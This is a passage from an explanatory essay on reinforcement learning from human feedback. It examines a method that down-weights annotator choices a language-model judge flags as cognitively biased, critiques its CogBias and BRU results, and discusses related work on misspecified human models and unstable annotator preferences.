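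The reward model is trained to reduce a loss that measures how badly it predicts people's choices. For one comparison, the loss is −log(logistic(βg)), where g is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Its slope with respect to g is −β × logistic(−βg). When the two rewards are equal, the slope is −β/2, so the pull toward the chosen answer is proportional to β. Without the shared factor of one half, three annotators who get the Linda problem wrong pull with a combined strength of 3 × 0.047 = 0.14, while one who gets it right pulls with 0.95. The reward model therefore moves toward the right answer despite the three-to-one majority. The pulls balance when the right answer's reward is about 2.6 higher than the wrong answer's.

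Lowering β for everyone would not have this effect. If all four comparisons have a β of 1, training settles where the biased answer's reward is 1.1 higher than the other answer's. If β is 0.1 for all four, the gap grows to 11, and the biased answer still wins. To overturn a three-to-one majority, the sound comparison needs a β more than three times that of each biased one.

D has to depend on both the question and the annotator's answer. If someone with statistical training answers the Linda problem correctly, her answer should keep its full weight, even though the question tends to cause bias. Horter and colleagues tested a version in which β depended only on how likely the question was to cause bias. The model trained this way was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for one trained with a fixed β.

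But once β depends on the choice, the formula no longer describes how anyone chooses, because the probabilities of the two possible choices don't add up to 1, as they do in the noisy-choice model. With the weights in the example and a right answer worth 1 more than the wrong one, the formula gives a 72% chance of choosing the right answer and a 49% chance of choosing the wrong one. Here β is the weight that the judge gives to a vote.

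### Results on two sets of questions

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions, with correct answers, about eight biases such as the gambler's fallacy. The CogBias dataset has roughly 29,000 questions about 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question's options to a sound answer and a biased one. For CogBias, the sound answer was the option that scored least biased on the dataset's own measure.

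The researchers simulated the human feedback. For each CogBias question, they created three comparisons that favored the biased answer and one that favored the sound answer, and they used the same ratio for BRU. GPT-5.2 Thinking judged the BRU answers. A much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged the CogBias answers by picking the more biased one in each pair, and the researchers converted its confidence into D. They counted a judge as accurate on a pair if it gave the biased answer the higher D.

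They then trained reward models and used them to train copies of another small model, Mistral-7B. The trained models had to choose between the two answers to questions they had not seen:

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 82.2% | 98.0% |
| Untrained model | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed or random β | about 2% | 9% to 10% |
| Trained with the judge's β | 67.6% | 49.2% |

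Training on mostly biased feedback with a fixed β made the model choose the biased answer almost every time. On CogBias, the judge's weights prevented this and raised accuracy 25 points above the untrained model's. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The CogBias training did little or no harm to performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

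The BRU result is much weaker. The test set had only 21 questions, so the 8-point lead over the untrained model amounts to fewer than two questions and could easily be chance. The trained model did only as well as a coin flip would. The judge's weights undid the damage from biased feedback, but the model did not learn to answer correctly, even though its judge was right 98% of the time. This may be because the model had only about 164 questions to learn from. When the researchers gave this model 100 CogBias questions about anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one sees, it got 44.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

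### Biases that the judge missed

The 67.6% average on CogBias combines very good results on some biases with very poor results on others. For 21 biases, the judge was more than 85% accurate, and the trained model was over 80 points more accurate than the fixed-β model. For four biases, the judge was less than 55% accurate, and the trained model gained at most 1 point over the fixed-β model. Across all 29 biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and this gain was 0.84.

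Horter and colleagues say that performance did not get worse even on the four biases where the judge was ineffective. They are comparing the model trained with the judge's weights to the fixed-β model, which had already lost almost all of its accuracy. The fixed-β model averaged 1.8% over the 29 biases, so it could have averaged at most about 13% on these four, even if all of its correct answers concerned them. The model trained with the judge's weights can therefore have averaged no more than about 14% on them. The untrained model got 42.4% overall. Unless it was unusually bad at these four biases, the training made the model much worse at them.

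The researchers also tested the method with a less reliable judge. They added random errors to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, then recalculated the weights. They measured how strongly the weights favored the sound answer when the judge was right, and how strongly they favored the biased answer when it was wrong. The ratio of the first to the second fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Because it stayed above 1, the researchers concluded that the method tolerates errors well. But they did not retrain the model with these weights, and a small average advantage is not enough when biased comparisons outnumber sound ones three to one. The results for individual biases are better evidence, and they suggest that the method depends heavily on the judge.

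### What the simulated feedback contributes

With the same three-to-one split on every question, the simulated votes say nothing about which answer is right on any particular one. They only push toward the biased answer, so everything the model learns about the right answers has to come from the judge. The results for other ratios of sound to biased comparisons on CogBias support this:

| Sound to biased comparisons | Fixed β | Judge's β |
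|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When the ratio is 1 to 1, the votes cancel out, so the fixed-β model does about as well as a coin flip. The other model gets 82.7%, almost exactly its judge's accuracy. More biased votes lower that model's accuracy, because the judge's weights have to overcome a larger majority.

The experiment therefore lacks an important comparison with a model trained only on the judge's verdicts. If that model did as well, the experiment would show only that a model can learn from another model's opinions. Real annotators know things that a judge doesn't, such as which of two explanations they found clearer. A good test would measure whether the method keeps that information while reducing the effect of the annotators' biases, which simulated votes can't show.

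The 82.2% accuracy on CogBias also depended on labeled examples. On some biases, the judge tended to rate the sound answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias, about 580 in all, to detect this and reverse the judge's scores. Reversing the scores turns a judge that is right about a bias only 20% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time. This correction is sensible and takes little effort, but someone must already know which answers are sound. They also used labeled examples to choose k and θ. For the Linda problem, the labels follow from the rules of probability. No comparable rules determine which of two replies to someone thinking about leaving her job is sound, so deciding which reply only a biased person would prefer requires a normative assumption.

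The researchers' settings for CogBias, k = 30 and θ = 0.40, would cause another problem with everyday feedback. With these settings, β drops from 0.953 at D = 0.3 to 0.047 at D = 0.5. The CogBias judge has to name one answer as the more biased, so if it sees no bias in either, its D should be about 0.5. Someone's choice between two poems would then count for almost nothing, even though it may be purely a matter of taste. The researchers expect other datasets to need different settings, but letting the judge answer "neither" would address the problem more directly.

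The feedback was simulated, so there were no annotators to ask whether the discounted choices were really mistakes. In a trial with real annotators, researchers could show them the choices that the judge flags, explain the suspected bias and let them choose again, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with gambles. If annotators kept most of the flagged choices, the judge would be discounting preferences.

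### Correcting for a bias instead of discounting it

Discounting a biased choice also discards information about the person. Chan and colleagues found that biased behavior can reveal more about a person's values than rational behavior does, provided the observer knows the bias.

In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic between two other cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing whatever she valued. One who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned had to work out which of four reward functions she had. Watching the three-step driver gave the observer about half the information needed to identify the reward function, while watching the seven-step driver gave almost none.

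A judge looking for bias would probably flag leaving the road to overtake as short-sighted. A β near zero would then make the learner ignore the act that shows how much the driver cares about speed.

Chan and colleagues also proved that in some situations, rational behavior reveals nothing about a person's reward function while some irrational behavior reveals it completely. In their experiments with small random worlds, every bias they tried except their version of loss aversion could make behavior more informative at some strength. However, an observer usually needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

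The same idea can apply to chatbot feedback. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that β is 1 and confident wording adds 2 to an answer's appeal, whatever the answer says. One annotator picks the confident answer over a plain one 70% of the time, and another picks it 95% of the time. By the noisy-choice formula, the confident answer's total appeal is higher than the plain one's by 0.85 for the first annotator and 2.94 for the second. Without the 2 added by the wording, the first annotator values the plain answer more, by 1.15, and the second values the confident answer more, by 0.94. A method that only discounted choices of the confident answer could easily miss that the two annotators value different answers.

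But subtracting 2 assumes that confident wording is worth nothing to the annotator. If she finds confident answers easier to follow, the correction removes part of her preference. Correcting for a bias therefore requires more knowledge than discounting it, because the observer has to know the bias's strength and direction as well as that it is a bias.

### The cost of a wrong model of people

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove two results about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

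The first is that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behavior and still lead to a very wrong reward function. The squared error can be more than half of the largest possible error. But this requires the person to deviate from the model at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely in practice.

The second result gives an upper limit on the error:

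expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is the KL divergence between the person's real behavior and the behavior the model predicts, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood of her actions changes as the assumed reward changes. The limit holds only if this likelihood has a single smooth peak, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding must never lead someone who already prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

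The limit on the error in the model can be too loose to be useful. One version covers people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes. Suppose a person chooses among four actions with rewards of at most 1, and each step of delay shrinks a reward to 95% of its value, while the model assumes 99%. The formula then guarantees only that the error is at most 640.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play could misjudge where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually mixed people's real behavior into its model of the players, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than no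 inference at all, because it is a large error to treat a strongly biased person as someone who makes only random mistakes.

These results offer limited reassurance about the judge's weights. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. In Lunar Lander, they also knew the true goal because they had set it. They count a model as better if it predicts behavior more accurately. But a judge of bias has to determine what a person would have chosen without the bias, and predicting her actual choices more accurately doesn't settle that.

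### Paternalism and intentions

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where a long history of psychological experiments shows that people choose less rationally. They also argue that biases help people decide quickly, but that models don't need these shortcuts and shouldn't pass them on to users who may accept their answers with little questioning.

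This defense works well for the Linda problem. An annotator comparing answers to a probability question presumably wants the chatbot to answer correctly, as does the user who will ask the question. If she chooses the wrong answer, giving her choice less weight serves her own aim.

The defense is weaker for choices that depend on what people value. Horter and colleagues list loss aversion and a strong preference for immediate rewards among the distortions that can affect feedback. Psychologists have studied both for decades, but economists still dispute whether loss aversion is a mistake, and some people keep a "biased" choice even after someone explains the conflict to them. The psychologists' experiments can show that people depart from a standard, but not that they would want a machine to hold them to it.

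In another 2026 study, Horter and colleagues report that in some circumstances people prefer a robot to act on the intent behind their words rather than the literal request. Horter's *Why We Need Fallible Humans in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who comes home and tells a robot carrying a heavy bag of groceries to "just toss it wherever". The person presumably doesn't want the robot to throw the bag.

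This supports correcting people when they misspeak, but it gives little guidance on whether to discount their judgments. The person with the groceries would agree at once that she didn't mean her words literally. An annotator who prefers the confident answer usually means her choice, and may object if she learns that a model discounted it. The robot can also ask the person what she meant before it acts, whereas an annotator may never find out that her choice counted for less.

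### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Horter and colleagues assume that annotators have true preferences that bias can hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that annotators sometimes have no preference. It draws on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

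They sort unreliable feedback into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer with no preference behind it. A *constructed preference* is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artifact* comes from the task, as when someone misunderstands the scale. The last type is a genuine preference that has not fully settled.

To look for these types, they used two datasets of ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

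Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, and people may have good reason to rate different replies differently. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, one prompt should seem more harmful than the other. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is better evidence that wording affected people's answers.

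The researchers then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated the same reply from the same model inconsistently:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct explanation of geocaching rules, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
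| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The 57% figure covers only the 44 cases, which the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't show how much feedback in general has no preference behind it. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether someone else had a preference. They called a case a non-attitude if the reply was clearly good or bad and they could see no plausible basis for a stable preference about it. The person who rated the greeting three ways may have had no opinion, or may have misread the scale once.

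Inconsistency can also affect the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out.

But the consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates every prompt near 100 will look consistent because her ratings have little room to vary, and this may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Removing annotators at random would also change the result on some closely divided prompts. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

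They consider the objection that people were not paying attention, and reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. They also accept that some unstable choices are useful. Someone who picks answer A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. They want to separate such choices from answers with no preference behind them and answers that vary with things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the options.

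If an annotator had no preference, there was nothing for bias to distort, and their choice should count for little whichever answer they picked. A judge that sees one comparison can only guess from the content whether the annotator had a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking some questions again at another time, in different words or with the options in a different order. Repeating even a small share of the questions could help developers find unstable answers.

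These checks would miss many of the biases that Horter and colleagues want to discount. An annotator who always thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller gives consistent answers, so she would pass. Someone who always prefers the more confident-sounding answer would also pass, and we couldn't tell from her consistency whether she likes confident answers or is fooled by them.
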